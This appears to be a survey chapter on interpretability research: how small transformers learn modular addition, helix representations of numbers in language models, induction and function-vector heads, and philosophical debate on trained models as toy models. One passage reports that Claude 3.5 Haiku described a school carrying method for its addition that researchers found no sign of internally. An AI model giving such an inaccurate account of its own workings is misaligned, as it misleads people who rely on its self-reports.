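| Remove any one of the five key frequencies from the output | Rises significantly |
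| Remove everything except the key frequencies from the output | Falls by 70% |
| Keep only the ten directions in the neurons' activity that carry the sines and cosines | Falls by 50% |
| Remove those ten directions and keep everything else | Rises to 5.27 |

Giving all 113 answers the same probability would produce a loss of about 4.73, so without the ten directions the network does worse than guessing. The two improvements are evidence against a second method that does not use these frequencies, because removing everything else should have made a network with such a method worse.

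Later researchers have found the same structure in other small networks. *Leaving the Cave by Breaking the Symmetry* (2026) reports that, in models trained on modular addition and subtraction in several artificial languages, five waves were enough to preserve a model's solution, and necessary for it. In *Assign and Add* (2026), modular addition is only one part of a larger task, yet the activity of a neuron in the trained model matches a formula from earlier theoretical work almost perfectly.

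### What happens during the delay

Once Nanda and colleagues knew the five key frequencies, they could use two measures to track how much the network had depended on them at earlier stages of training. The restricted loss is the loss when only the key frequencies remain in the output, so it falls as the general method develops. The excluded loss is the loss on the training pairs when the key frequencies are removed. It stays low while the network depends on memorized answers and rises as the network comes to depend on the general method.

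| Phase | Passes through the data | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Memorization | 0 to 1,400 | The training loss and the excluded loss fall, while the test loss stays high |
| Circuit formation | 1,400 to 9,400 | The excluded loss rises and the restricted loss starts to fall, while the training and test losses stay flat |
| Cleanup | 9,400 to 14,000 | The test loss suddenly drops, and the weights shrink sharply |

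The general method develops gradually over thousands of passes in which the network's accuracy hardly changes. The sudden improvement comes when the network loses its memorized answers. Weight decay favours this change because the general method fits the training pairs with smaller weights than memorization does. Without weight decay or a similar constraint, the networks did not grok this task. With enough training data, the training and test losses fell together.

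Barez and colleagues describe a related account by Vikrant Varma and colleagues, in which a network can form both a memorizing circuit and a general one, and weight decay favours whichever needs smaller weights. Memorizing more pairs takes larger weights, but the general method needs weights of the same size however many pairs there are. Below some threshold size of training set, weight decay should therefore favour memorizing. Varma and colleagues predicted that a network that had already generalized would go back to memorizing if they continued its training on a set below the threshold, and that a network trained on a set near the threshold would generalize only partly. They confirmed both predictions, which supports the account more strongly than a good fit to known training curves would, because other mechanisms might also produce those curves.

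Nanda and colleagues could define the measures only after they understood how the trained network worked, and they had no general way to predict when the jump would happen.

### Clocks and pizzas

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) found in *The Clock and the Pizza* that small networks can solve the same task in another way. They called the method that Nanda and colleagues described the "clock". The clock has to multiply values that depend on *a* by values that depend on *b*, which an attention head can do. Zhong and colleagues trained networks to add modulo 59, and in some of them fixed the attention so that it could only average the two inputs.

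These networks still arranged the numbers in circles, but they used the point halfway between the two numbers. According to the rules of trigonometry, this midpoint is

cos(w(a − b)/2) × (cos(w(a + b)/2), sin(w(a + b)/2))

On a twelve-hour clock, the midpoint of 7 and 8 lies in the direction of half past seven, and the midpoint of 1 and 2 lies in the opposite direction, at half past one. Both pairs add up to 3 on this clock, and both midpoints lie on the same line through the centre. Each possible sum has its own line, so the network only has to find the line nearest to the midpoint. The method is named after pizza because the regions around the lines look like slices. It uses absolute values, which ReLU neurons can easily compute, instead of multiplication.

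The score for answer c is now

|cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

The extra factor makes the pizza algorithm unreliable when the two numbers are on opposite sides of the circle. For example, the midpoint of 1 and 7 is the centre of the clock, and so is the midpoint of 2 and 8, although the sums differ. No two numbers are exactly opposite each other modulo 59, but some are close to it. The network compensates by using several circles, in which different pairs are nearly opposite. It answered 32.8% of the pairs correctly with one circle, 91.4% with three, and 100% with all six.

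To check which method such a network used, Zhong and colleagues restricted it to one circle at a time and compared its output with both formulas. The pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance in the output, and the clock formula about 75%.

They then varied the strength of attention between the two extremes. Weak attention usually led to pizzas and strong attention to clocks, with a fairly sharp transition. Wider networks needed stronger attention to become clocks. Many networks seemed to be neither clocks nor pizzas. By a strict standard, only 34% of the one-layer transformers arranged the numbers in circles, and the share was between 6% and 12% for transformers with two to four layers. Some of the others placed the numbers along a line or a more complicated curve, and Zhong and colleagues left these methods for later study.

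Nanda and colleagues' explanation may therefore be correct for their network but wrong for another small transformer that has learned the same task equally well.

### Whether the two methods are really different

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, argue that clocks and pizzas are the same algorithm. They grouped neurons by frequency and examined what each group received as input, before the ReLU. A typical neuron in the first layer receives

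cos(wa + φ) + cos(wb + φ′)

where φ and φ′ are fixed angles. If they are equal for every neuron in the group, the whole group's input depends only on cos(wa) + cos(wb) and sin(wa) + sin(wb), which is twice the midpoint in the pizza algorithm. In hundreds of trained networks, with fixed or ordinary attention, the two angles were nearly always close. Even in a clock network that Zhong and colleagues had published, two dimensions accounted for more than 99% of the variance, and the points filled a disc instead of lying on a circle. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues conclude that the clock is possible in theory but does not arise naturally in practice.

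*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) gives a more abstract description that fits both clock and pizza networks. In a network that adds modulo 59, neurons with frequency 15 respond strongly to numbers about four apart (59/15 ≈ 3.9). Each frequency therefore narrows the answer down to a set of evenly spaced numbers, and only the correct answer belongs to all of the sets. This resembles the Chinese remainder theorem, by which, for example, the remainders after division by 3 and by 4 determine a number from 0 to 11.

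The two sides partly measured different things. Zhong and colleagues relied largely on the output, where the correct answer's score depended strongly on the distance between a and b in a pizza network but much less in a clock network. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues looked mainly at an earlier stage. Two networks may take in the numbers in the same way but process them differently afterward. Whether they count as using the same algorithm depends on how much detail the definition of "algorithm" includes.

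The dispute is partly about words, but it also concerns the step in which a and b become a + b. The findings about the circles, the small number of frequencies and the final scores have held up well. Nanda and colleagues inferred from the neurons' activity that the network multiplies sines and cosines. If Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues are right, networks of this kind start by adding them. Simon and colleagues consider complexity, not opacity, the main obstacle to a theory of deep learning. Here, two groups could read every weight of the same small networks and still reached different conclusions.

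A similar disagreement arose over networks that learn to combine elements of other groups. A group is a set with a rule for combining any two elements that can always be undone, and modular addition gives the simplest example. Permutations, the ways of rearranging several objects, also form groups, but the order in which two permutations are combined usually matters. In 2023 Bilal Chughtai, Lawrence Chan and Neel Nanda claimed that the rotation algorithm extends to all groups, with suitable matrices in place of rotations. In 2024 Dashiell Stander and colleagues instead used cosets to explain networks that combine permutations. Cosets are equal-sized blocks into which a group divides. For example, the hours of a clock divide into {0, 3, 6, 9}, {1, 4, 7, 10} and {2, 5, 8, 11}. A network can find the answer by working out which block contains it under several different divisions. Wilson Wu and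 colleagues then proposed an account meant to unify the two explanations. The evenly spaced sets in modular addition are approximate cosets, so the two kinds of explanation may often describe the same computation.

### Numbers on a helix

In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) looked for the clock algorithm in three language models with about 6 to 8 billion weights. They used the 10,000 ordinary sums of two whole numbers from 0 to 99. GPT-J answered 80.5% of them correctly, Pythia-6.9B 77.2% and Llama3.1-8B 98.0%.

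The models' vectors for numbers contained waves that repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers, and a component that grows steadily with the number. A circle combined with a steady rise makes a helix, like a spiral staircase. Kantamneni and Tegmark's version has four circles, one for each period, and one line, so it describes a number a with nine values: a itself, and a sine and a cosine for each period.

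To test whether the models use this structure, they ran a model on one sum and saved its vector for the first number. They then ran it on a sum with a different first number, replaced that number's vector with a reconstruction of the saved one, and measured how much the score of the first sum's answer rose. For GPT-J, they compared the helix with other ways of summarizing the vector in nine values, and repeated the test on other tasks.

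| What the researchers put in | Rise in score, a + b | Rise in score, a × 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| The complete vector | 8.34 | 7.86 |
| The helix | 7.21 | 5.16 |
| The nine directions in which the vectors vary most | 6.13 | 6.65 |
| A polynomial with nine terms | 3.09 | 4.84 |

For addition, the helix preserved most of what the model uses and did better than the other summaries. Removing the helix from the vector harmed addition about as much as removing the whole vector. A helix fitted to the numbers in a random order had no such effect. For multiplication by 1.5, the helix did worse than the nine main directions, so the vectors must contain something besides the helix that matters for that task.

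In GPT-J, a few attention heads copy the helices for a and b to the last position in the text. The neurons in layers 14 to 18 build a helix for a + b, and later layers turn it into an answer. The helix's circle with period 10 represents the last digit, and each unit on it is 36 degrees. To add 36 and 59, the model can use the positions of 6, at 216°, and 9, at 324°. These angles add up to 540°, which is the same position as 180°, or 5. On the circle with period 100, the sum is 129.6° + 212.4° = 342°, the position of 95.

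Kantamneni and Tegmark do not know how the neurons get from the helices for a and b to the one for a + b. They suspect that the neurons use trigonometric identities, but they couldn't isolate the calculation, and they point out that Nanda and colleagues couldn't either. Researchers still dispute the same step in small networks. Kantamneni and Tegmark also accept that the clock may be only one of several methods that a language model uses together. The helix for a + b had less effect in Llama3.1-8B than in the other two models.

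### Two paths to 95

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's commercial models, computed 36 + 59. They replaced its neurons with a more interpretable substitute, related to a sparse autoencoder, and mapped how the substitute's features affected one another. They found two main paths. One combined approximate sizes, a number near 36 and a number near 60, into a sum near 92. The other combined the last digits, 6 and 9, into a sum ending in 5, and together the two paths gave 95.

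The last-digit path depended on features that acted like entries in an addition table. One responded whenever the model had to add a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9, even in a table of astronomical measurements or in the date of a journal article.

A mathematical reason for an intermediate step of this kind is that no single feature can respond to all pairs that add up to 5 and to no others. Before its nonlinearity, a feature's input is the sum of a part that depends on a and a part that depends on b. The inputs for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 therefore have the same total as the inputs for 1 + 3 and 2 + 4. If a feature is active for the first two pairs because both inputs are positive, at least one of the other two inputs must be positive, so the feature also responds to a pair that doesn't add up to 5.

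The researchers tested the paths by suppressing features. Suppressing the features for a number ending in 6 changed the answer from 95 to 98. The path for approximate size was mostly unaffected, and the new last digit matched that of 9 + 9. By the same reasoning, suppressing the features for 9 should have given 92, but the answer was 91. The separation into two paths is well supported, but the diagram does not predict every effect.

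When the researchers asked the model how it had found the answer, it described the method taught in school of adding the ones, carrying the 1 and then adding the tens. They found no sign of this method inside the model.

### Rotation or a bag of heuristics

Yaniv Nikankin and colleagues had already argued that language models do arithmetic without any single algorithm. They attributed correct answers to a "bag of heuristics", in which many neurons each recognize a simple pattern, such as a result in a certain range or with a certain last digit. No one pattern determines the answer, but together they favour the correct one. Anthropic's researchers considered their own findings broadly consistent with this.

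The heuristics and the helix can describe the same neuron. For example, if a neuron's input is a wave that repeats every ten numbers, and the neuron is active only near the top of the wave, it might respond to sums that end in 4, 5 or 6. It would be correct to describe this as either a wave or a heuristic about the last digit. According to *Close enough?* (2026), an earlier study by Zhou and colleagues found that layers of neurons use slow waves to approximate the size of an answer, while attention layers use fast waves for modular arithmetic. The two paths in Claude 3.5 Haiku divide the work in a similar way.

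Adding by rotation still differs from using a memorized table of single-digit sums, because rotation handles all the pairs with one procedure, while the table has separate entries for 6 + 9 and 7 + 8. Anthropic's researchers also found important features that no combination of the helix's waves describes well, such as one for numbers that begin with 95.

Recent work has made the conflict clearer but has not settled it. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) finds that a Llama model uses ordinary base-10 addition to answer questions about cyclic concepts, although modular addition would be the natural method. The researchers located waves with periods such as 2, 5 and 10 in the model while it was adding numbers, and changing these waves also steered its answers to the cyclic questions. This is good evidence that the waves affect the answers. But the study also shows that a language model can do an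 ordinary sum first instead of performing the toy network's task, even where that task seems to fit exactly.

*Convergent Evolution* (2026) finds that models with similar representations of numbers can differ fundamentally in how those representations function. When researchers trained models on addition from scratch, the result depended on how they split numbers into tokens. If a sum took up several tokens, the model had to add modulo 1,000 to produce each one, and it developed circles. If the sum was a single token, several strategies worked, and whether the model developed circles depended on the training method. Finding a helix in a language model is therefore not enough to show that it adds by rotation.

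Studies of heuristics have a similar problem. *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026), which is about comparing measurements rather than adding numbers, states that its methods do not uniquely identify the mechanism a model uses. A combination of simple rules can predict a model's answers even if the model computes them in some other way.

### Explaining the toy and explaining the target

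As with superposition, how the toy model works and how its target works are separate questions. The evidence supports a how-actually explanation of the network that Nanda and colleagues studied. The network represents numbers as angles at five frequencies and scores the answers with cosines, and it fails without those frequencies. Researchers still dispute one step, but they agree that these parts produce the network's answers. The same algorithm is only a how-possibly explanation of how a large language model adds.

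In Verreault-Julien's notation, p is the fact that GPT-J gives correct sums, and q is the claim that it adds by rotating angles. The small network shows that a transformer can learn to add this way, which supports ◇(p because q). Kantamneni and Tegmark's interventions show that GPT-J actually uses the information in the helix. This gives a how-actually explanation of which quantities matter, but only a how-possibly explanation of how the model combines them.

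Nanda and colleagues hoped that their methods for studying grokking would help to explain abilities that appear suddenly in larger models. Their network improved suddenly because it was trained on the same few thousand pairs thousands of times, memorized them and then slowly lost the memorized answers under weight decay. A language model is usually trained on most of its text only a few times. If one of its abilities appears suddenly, a hidden circuit may have been forming for some time, but to show this, researchers would have to find the circuit in the language model and follow its growth.

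An experiment could test whether a language model adds by using a table of digit sums or by rotating angles. If it uses a table, disabling the entry for 6 and 9 should spoil sums such as 36 + 59 and 16 + 29 but not 37 + 58, which has the same answer as 36 + 59. If it rotates angles, disabling the neurons that combine them on the circle with period 10 should affect the last digit whichever digits are added. Anthropic's researchers suppressed the entry for 6 and 9 in the sum 36 + 59 and found that the answers spread over a range of about five. Repeating this on all 10,000 sums, and also disabling the neurons that build the helix in GPT-J, would show how much of each model's addition depends on either method.

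## Induction heads, from two-layer transformers to large language models

Some toy transformers are trained to predict the next token of a text, as large language models are, rather than to perform an artificial task like modular addition. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues discovered induction heads in such a model and described them in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021). These are attention heads that continue repeated patterns. If "A B" occurred earlier in the text and A appears again, an induction head makes the model more likely to predict B.

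Large language models also contain heads that behave this way. A stronger claim is that these heads account for most in-context learning, a model's ability to improve at a task by using information in its prompt, without any change to its weights. Later experiments have supported the first claim and narrowed the second.

### What the toy transformer leaves out

Elhage and colleagues removed the MLP layers, which process each token's vector separately and contain about two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters. They kept at most two layers of attention heads, whereas the language model GPT-3 has 96 attention layers and 96 MLP layers. They left out the MLP layers partly because they had made little progress in understanding them, and they call the omission a major weakness of their work. Minimalism can't justify it, because nobody had shown that MLP layers make no difference to in-context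 learning.

With no attention layers, the model can predict the next token only from the current one, for example "Obama" after "Barack". One layer of attention adds rules about three tokens. If "keep" appeared earlier and the current token is "in", a head can make "mind" more likely. A head computes where to attend separately from how the attended token affects the prediction, so a head that has learned both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" also makes "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind" more likely.

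Most heads in the one-layer model copy earlier tokens to places where they could plausibly come next. But these heads can't look up what followed the current token the last time it occurred.

### How two heads complete a pattern

Suppose that a story has mentioned "Mrs Dursley" and the model has just reached "Mrs" again. For simplicity, treat each word as one token. Two heads in different layers work together to predict "Dursley":

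1. In the first layer, a head at every position attends to the token just before it and copies information about that token. The vector at "Dursley" now contains the information that "Mrs" came before it.
2. In the second layer, the induction head at the new "Mrs" looks for positions that follow an earlier "Mrs". The best match is "Dursley".
3. The induction head copies the identity of "Dursley" to the current position, which raises the probability of "Dursley" as the next token.

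If tⱼ is the token at position j, the query qᵢ represents tᵢ, but the key kⱼ represents the token before tⱼ, which is tⱼ₋₁. Position i therefore attends strongly to position j when tⱼ₋₁ = tᵢ, and the value vⱼ raises the predicted probability that tⱼ comes next. If there is no match, the head attends to a special token at the start of the text and does nothing.

Elhage and colleagues tested this account on sequences of random tokens repeated three times, where ordinary patterns of language are no help. The heads still attended to the tokens that would come next. Their weights also had the mathematical properties needed for matching and copying.

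One ordinary layer is not enough because its keys depend only on the token at each position, not on the token before it. A very large one-layer transformer could in principle do the task, but Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky proved in *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task* (2024) that its size must grow in proportion to the length of the text. Size here means the number of heads times the length of the vectors times the number of bits per number. With two layers, it is enough for the size to grow with the logarithm of the text's length.

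Their proof uses a sequence that contains many unknown bits, each preceded by a marker. One marker is a question mark, and the sequence ends with another question mark, so the correct output is the bit after the first question mark. In a single layer, the bits' contribution to each head's output does not depend on which marker is the question mark. The heads must therefore pass on enough information to recover any of the bits, which requires more capacity as the sequence gets longer.

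### The abrupt change early in training

In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) studied 34 transformers, the largest with 40 layers and 13 billion parameters. They could not work out the mechanism from the weights of models with MLP layers, so they defined induction heads by their behaviour on repeated random tokens. An induction head must attend to the token that followed the current token's earlier occurrence and make that token more likely to be predicted next. An induction head in a large model therefore need not use the same circuit as the toy model. In GPT-2, they saw evidence of a different mechanism, which uses token positions.

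"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" measured in-context learning by how much lower the loss was at the 500th token of a text than at the 50th. In models with more than one layer, this difference rose abruptly from less than 0.15 to about 0.4, usually after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training. Since the loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability of the correct token, a difference of 0.4 corresponds to a probability about 1.5 times as high. During the same period, induction heads formed and the training loss showed a bump. In the one-layer model, no induction heads formed and in-context learning hardly improved.

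To test whether the two changes were connected, Olsson and colleagues altered some small models so that each key was a mixture of the current token's key and the previous token's:

kⱼ′ = σkⱼ + (1 − σ)kⱼ₋₁

Training sets σ, a number between 0 and 1. The change lets a single layer form an induction head, which ordinarily takes two layers. One-layer models with the change developed in-context learning, and two-layer models developed it earlier than before. When the researchers disabled induction heads in small attention-only models, almost all the in-context learning disappeared.

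In the 13-billion-parameter model, they also found induction heads that did more than copy. One helped translate between English, French and German. Another worked on lists of labelled word pairs, in which, for example, a month and an animal had the label 0, while a colour and a fruit had the label 3. On such lists, it gave about 65% of its attention to earlier examples of the correct category.

Olsson and colleagues graded their six lines of evidence separately for small and large models. The table gives their grades for the claim that induction heads account for most in-context learning.

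| Line of evidence | Small attention-only models | Large models |
|---|---|---|
| Induction heads and in-context learning appear together | Medium, correlational | Medium, correlational |
| Changing the design shifts both together | Medium, interventional | Weak, interventional |
| Disabling the heads reduces in-context learning | Strong, causal | No grade |
| Some induction heads also do abstract tasks | No grade | Plausibility |
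| The known mechanism should help in-context learning | Weak, mechanistic | No grade |
| Small and large models show similar patterns | No grade | Analogy |
| Overall | Strong, causal | Medium, correlational |

They gave an overall grade of "medium" to the weaker claim that induction heads contribute something in large models, based on correlations and knowledge of the mechanism. They had not disabled heads in their full-scale models. They also noted that, at the time of the abrupt change, a model may be learning the general ability to combine attention heads across layers, which would be a common cause of induction heads and other useful mechanisms.

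### Disabling heads in larger models

Later studies have confirmed that induction heads are common. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) finds them in all eight small open models it examines, with top scores between 0.869 and 0.978 on a test where a random head would score about 0.011. But disabling the MLP layer next to the top induction head harmed copying about as much as disabling the head itself, or more. MLP layers, which the toy transformer omits, therefore matter even for copying.

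In *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*, Crosbie and Shutova (2024) disabled heads in two larger models, Llama-3-8B and InternLM2-20B. In one set of tasks, the model received letter sequences labeled "Foo" if they followed a pattern and "Bar" if they didn't, and then had to label a new sequence. In another, it had to distinguish pairs such as a fruit and an animal from pairs such as a piece of furniture and a profession. The table shows Llama-3-8B's accuracy (%) after ten examples, where guessing would give 50%.

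| Task | All heads | Without top 1% of induction heads | Without 1% of heads at random | Without top 3% of induction heads | Without 3% of heads at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repetition (X H X H) | 91.3 | 59.7 | 85.9 | 51.5 | 79.7 |
| Recursion (V D D D) | 91.5 | 67.9 | 86.5 | 52.9 | 84.6 |
| Centre-embedding (X B V B X) | 80.4 | 53.0 | 74.6 | 50.7 | 71.5 |
| Pairs of words | 99.4 | 96.2 | 99.3 | 69.4 | 98.3 |

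Llama-3-8B has 1,024 heads, so disabling about ten of them removed most of its advantage over guessing on the repetition task. In a separate test, Crosbie and Shutova left the heads in place but stopped them from attending to tokens that had followed earlier tokens similar to the current one. Doing this to 3% of the heads lowered accuracy on the repetition task to 58.7%.

These effects are large, but they don't show that the heads matter because they copy. In a list of labelled examples, every label follows a similar token, so this second intervention also stops the heads from using the labels in any other way.

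### Function-vector heads

Another kind of head may be more important for learning a task from examples. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) describes how Eric Todd and colleagues added up the outputs of a few attention heads while a model worked through examples of a task. When they inserted the sum, called a function vector, into the model's activations on an unrelated prompt, the model performed the task there.

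In *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026), a function vector for the pattern ABA raised the accuracy of Google's Gemma 2-2B from 1% to 86% on prompts without examples. With random vectors of the same length, accuracy was 0.5%.

*Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) compares induction heads with function-vector heads in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. To identify function-vector heads, Yin and Steinhardt gave a model examples with shuffled answers, so that the examples no longer showed the task. They then replaced one head's output with its average output on correct examples and measured how much this raised the probability of the right answer.

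The top 2% of heads by this measure and the top 2% of induction heads did not overlap in seven of the models, and overlapped by 5% to 15% in the others. But the two scores were correlated, and in most models function-vector heads ranked around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction. An experiment that disables induction heads may therefore also disable heads that matter because they carry function vectors.

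To separate the two, Yin and Steinhardt disabled the heads with the highest induction scores, between 1% and 20% of all heads, but spared the top 2% of function-vector heads. They tested the models on 19 tasks with ten examples per prompt. In models with more than a billion parameters, disabling these induction heads reduced accuracy about as little as disabling random heads. Disabling function-vector heads while sparing the top induction heads still reduced it substantially. The gap grew with model size, and in the smallest model disabling either kind of head had similar effects.

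The measure that Olsson and colleagues had used gave the opposite result. In models with more than 345 million parameters, disabling induction heads reduced the loss difference between the 50th and 500th tokens more than disabling function-vector heads did. Much of the disagreement therefore comes from using "in-context learning" in two senses. Induction heads help a model predict later tokens of a long text, but they do much less to help it work out a task from a few examples.

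Crosbie and Shutova tested learning from examples, but they didn't exclude heads with high function-vector scores from their ablations. Their tasks also required the model to output a label that was already in the prompt, which may favour copying. Either difference could explain the large effects they found.

### Training a model not to copy

Induction heads could still be necessary during training. Yin and Steinhardt followed seven models through training. Induction heads appeared after about 1,000 of 143,000 steps, and function-vector heads after about 16,000. Many function-vector heads started with high induction scores, which later fell. Yin and Steinhardt conjectured that induction heads are an early version of function-vector heads.

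Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025, *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*) tested the importance of this early stage by weakening the training signal for copying. They trained two models with a billion parameters each on the same text. For one model, the loss excluded every token that an induction head could have predicted from an earlier pair of tokens. The excluded tokens made up 31.7% of the text.

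After 5,000 steps, the ordinary model correctly continued a repeated random sequence 93.7% of the time, and the altered model only 13.3% of the time. A third model, for which the researchers left out the same number of tokens at random, scored 93.5%. Only one of the altered model's 128 heads ever scored above 80% on the test for induction heads, compared with 12 in the ordinary model.

Şahin and colleagues then gave both models 34 tasks in which the model has to produce the answer itself, such as completing "Greece: Athens, China: Beijing, Egypt:" with "Cairo". The altered model averaged 19.5% and the ordinary one 20.6%. When no example in the prompt had the same answer as the question, the altered model did better, with 22.1% against 15.1%. It learned these tasks at about the same time as the ordinary model, without the abrupt change, and it still developed function-vector heads.

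This is strong evidence that models can learn such tasks without the sudden formation of many induction heads. These heads may still play a smaller role, because the training weakened copying without eliminating it. Both models also performed poorly on many of the tasks. Larger models might develop differently, although a comparison at 2.8 billion parameters showed similar trends.

The experiment also explains why the loss difference had risen so abruptly. When Şahin and colleagues measured the difference only on tokens that copying couldn't predict, the jump in the ordinary model disappeared. The original measure had mostly reflected the model's ability to copy, which often helps it predict ordinary text because so much of that text is repetitive.

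### Results from 2026

Kapl, Maile and colleagues (2026), in *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models*, repeated Yin and Steinhardt's comparison on three models in the 3-billion-parameter class. One was an ordinary transformer, one began training with four layers and grew by copying them, and one used some of its layers twice for each token. In all three, disabling function-vector heads harmed learning from examples more than disabling induction heads did, and the reverse was true for the loss difference.

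But when the researchers disabled larger shares of the heads, losing induction heads harmed learning from examples more in the two unusual models than in the ordinary one. A mechanism's importance may therefore depend on how developers build a model as well as its size.

Function-vector heads may not be a single mechanism either. *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations* (Wang, 2026) found that, in three small language models, some candidate heads supported the right answer while others suppressed it. Disabling the suppressing heads raised accuracy by 2.4 to 6.8 percentage points. Explaining in-context learning by function-vector heads instead of induction heads therefore still leaves much of the mechanism unknown.

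### A real disposition and the effects it produces

The test with repeated random tokens shows that large models contain heads with a real disposition to continue patterns. But a real disposition need not have produced the phenomenon in question, as Verreault-Julien argues about mild preferences in cities. A large model with induction heads can answer "Cairo" after two examples of countries and their capitals, but the experiments with disabled heads suggest that these heads explain little of why it does so. The evidence strongly supports induction heads as the explanation when a model predicts "Dursley" more confidently the second time the name appears.

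However, disabling a head can fail to reveal its causal role if another part of the network compensates for the loss. Function-vector heads might compensate for missing induction heads, which would make induction heads look less important than they are in the intact model. In Yin and Steinhardt's reverse experiment, induction heads could not make up for the loss of function-vector heads, which limits how much induction heads could be contributing.

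## Machine-learning models as toy models, and toy models of machine-learning models

Researchers train toy transformers to learn about larger networks, but philosophers have applied the idea of a toy model to machine learning in two other ways. One proposal treats a trained model that scientists use, for example to predict disease, as a toy model of the world. Another treats a short list of rules that imitates such a model as a toy model of that model. The two targets are easy to confuse, and *Scientific Inference With Interpretable Machine Learning* (2022) points out that it is often unclear whether an explanation concerns a machine-learning model or the phenomenon it models.

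### Link uncertainty

Neural networks are opaque, meaning that even their builders can't follow how they arrive at a particular output. In *Understanding from Machine Learning Models*, Sullivan (2022) argues that an opaque network can still help people understand the world. She argues that the main obstacle to such understanding is link uncertainty, a lack of scientific evidence connecting the model to the phenomenon.

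Sullivan begins with Schelling's model. What we can learn from it about segregation depends on evidence that people's preferences cause them to move, not on whether someone runs it on a computer or with coins on a Go board. In her view, the model explained only how segregation could arise until researchers tested it against real cities many years later, and even then the evidence was limited.

Her main example from machine learning is Deep Patient, a network that Miotto and colleagues at Mount Sinai described in 2016. They trained it on the medical records of about 700,000 patients and tested its predictions on 76,214 patients who had received a new diagnosis in 2014. From the earlier records, the network predicted which of 78 medical problems, including schizophrenia, severe diabetes and certain cancers, each patient would develop. It was more accurate than competing models.

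However, Deep Patient had trouble predicting diabetes without complications, which should have been easy. Its builders suspected this was because doctors screen for diabetes at routine check-ups, so the number of tests in a patient's record is a poor predictor of who will develop it. Sullivan takes this as a sign that the network partly tracks doctors' decisions to order tests. Such decisions can predict a diagnosis without having anything to do with the cause of the disease.

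Sullivan therefore holds that Deep Patient gives only how-possibly explanations, along with correlations that deserve further study. Researchers could reduce the link uncertainty by checking these correlations with other statistical models, following patients over many years or running clinical trials.

Sullivan argues that opacity is not the problem by comparing Deep Patient with two image classifiers that are just as opaque. One identifies melanoma, a skin cancer, from photographs. Doctors already have extensive evidence that a mole's appearance is related to cancer, so Sullivan thinks this network can help explain why a particular mole needs a biopsy. The other uses photographs of faces to predict whether people are gay or straight. Its builders presented it as support for a theory about hormones before birth, but they acknowledged that it also used cues from grooming and the conventions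 of dating-profile pictures. Sullivan concludes that it gives no understanding of the origins of sexual orientation.

### Trained models as toy models

Sullivan later developed the comparison with Schelling into the general thesis that trained models used in science work like highly idealized toy models. Trained models have targets in the world, which they distort. The melanoma network, for example, works on pictures shrunk to 299 by 299 pixels, and a trained network may rely on a proxy instead of a cause. Like an autonomous toy model, a trained model needs outside support before it can explain how something actually happens.

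A confirmed theory rarely provides this support. *Machine Learning and Theory-Ladenness* (Termine, Ratti and Facchini, 2024) argues that scientists build machine-learning models mostly without regard to the theories of the field in which they use them. Deep Patient's builders used some medical knowledge, for instance when they left out HIV because behaviour plays such a large part in it, but no theory of disease determined the network's weights.

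Jensen (2026), in *Uncertainties about Link Uncertainty*, argues that Sullivan overstates how much trained models explain. She attributes the lack of understanding to mechanism uncertainty, meaning uncertainty about the causal mechanisms behind the dependencies a model has found. She regards trained models as phenomenological models, which are well grounded in data but leave the mechanism open. Kepler's laws, a familiar example of such a description, gave the shapes and periods of the planets' orbits decades before Newton explained them.

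Jensen's distinction shows how Schelling's model differs from Deep Patient. Schelling proposed a mechanism but didn't show that it operated in any city. Deep Patient's predictions fit real patients' records, but the network provides no mechanism. In Verreault-Julien's notation, ◇(p because q), p might be the fact that a patient developed diabetes, but the network doesn't provide a q. If a certain blood test often precedes the diagnosis, researchers have to think of possible explanations themselves, such as that the test detects an early stage of the disease or that doctors order it because they already suspect the disease.

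Räz and Beisbart (2022) raise a similar objection in *The Importance of Understanding Deep Learning*. Sullivan says that Deep Patient can explain how it is possible to predict many diseases with a single model. Räz and Beisbart reply that this answers a question about predictive modelling, not about disease.

Sullivan has not answered Jensen directly, but she has replied to a related criticism by Michael Tamir and Elay Shech, who hold that trained models help people understand relationships in the data and should not be expected to give causal explanations. In *Link Uncertainty, Implementation, and ML Opacity* (2022), she says that a model need not be an explanation itself but can suggest a causal hypothesis, which becomes part of an explanation once other research supports it.

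This is a good defence of using such models, but it makes Deep Patient a source of hypotheses, a role that Räz and Beisbart also accept. Jensen's term "phenomenological model" therefore seems to fit Deep Patient better than "toy model".

More accurate predictions would not supply the missing mechanism. McCormick (2026), in *Prioritize Identifying Structure, Not Complex Models, for Scientific Discovery*, argues that when a model has many inputs that are only proxies for the real causes, many incompatible mechanisms usually fit the data equally well. Buijsman, in *Causal scientific explanations from Machine Learning*, is more hopeful about models built specifically to infer causes, but notes that standard machine-learning models can't be used in the same way.

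### Whether opacity matters

Räz and Beisbart mainly object that opacity does limit understanding. Sullivan compared opacity to not knowing how a computer calculates a factorial, such as 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24. A climate scientist whose program uses factorials doesn't need to know in what order the computer multiplies the numbers. But the scientist does know what a factorial is, and Räz and Beisbart point out that nobody has a comparably short description of what a trained network computes. Even for black-and-white images of 28 by 28 pixels, there are 2⁷⁸⁴, or about 10²³⁶, possible inputs, while the standard collection of handwritten digits contains only 70,000 labelled images.

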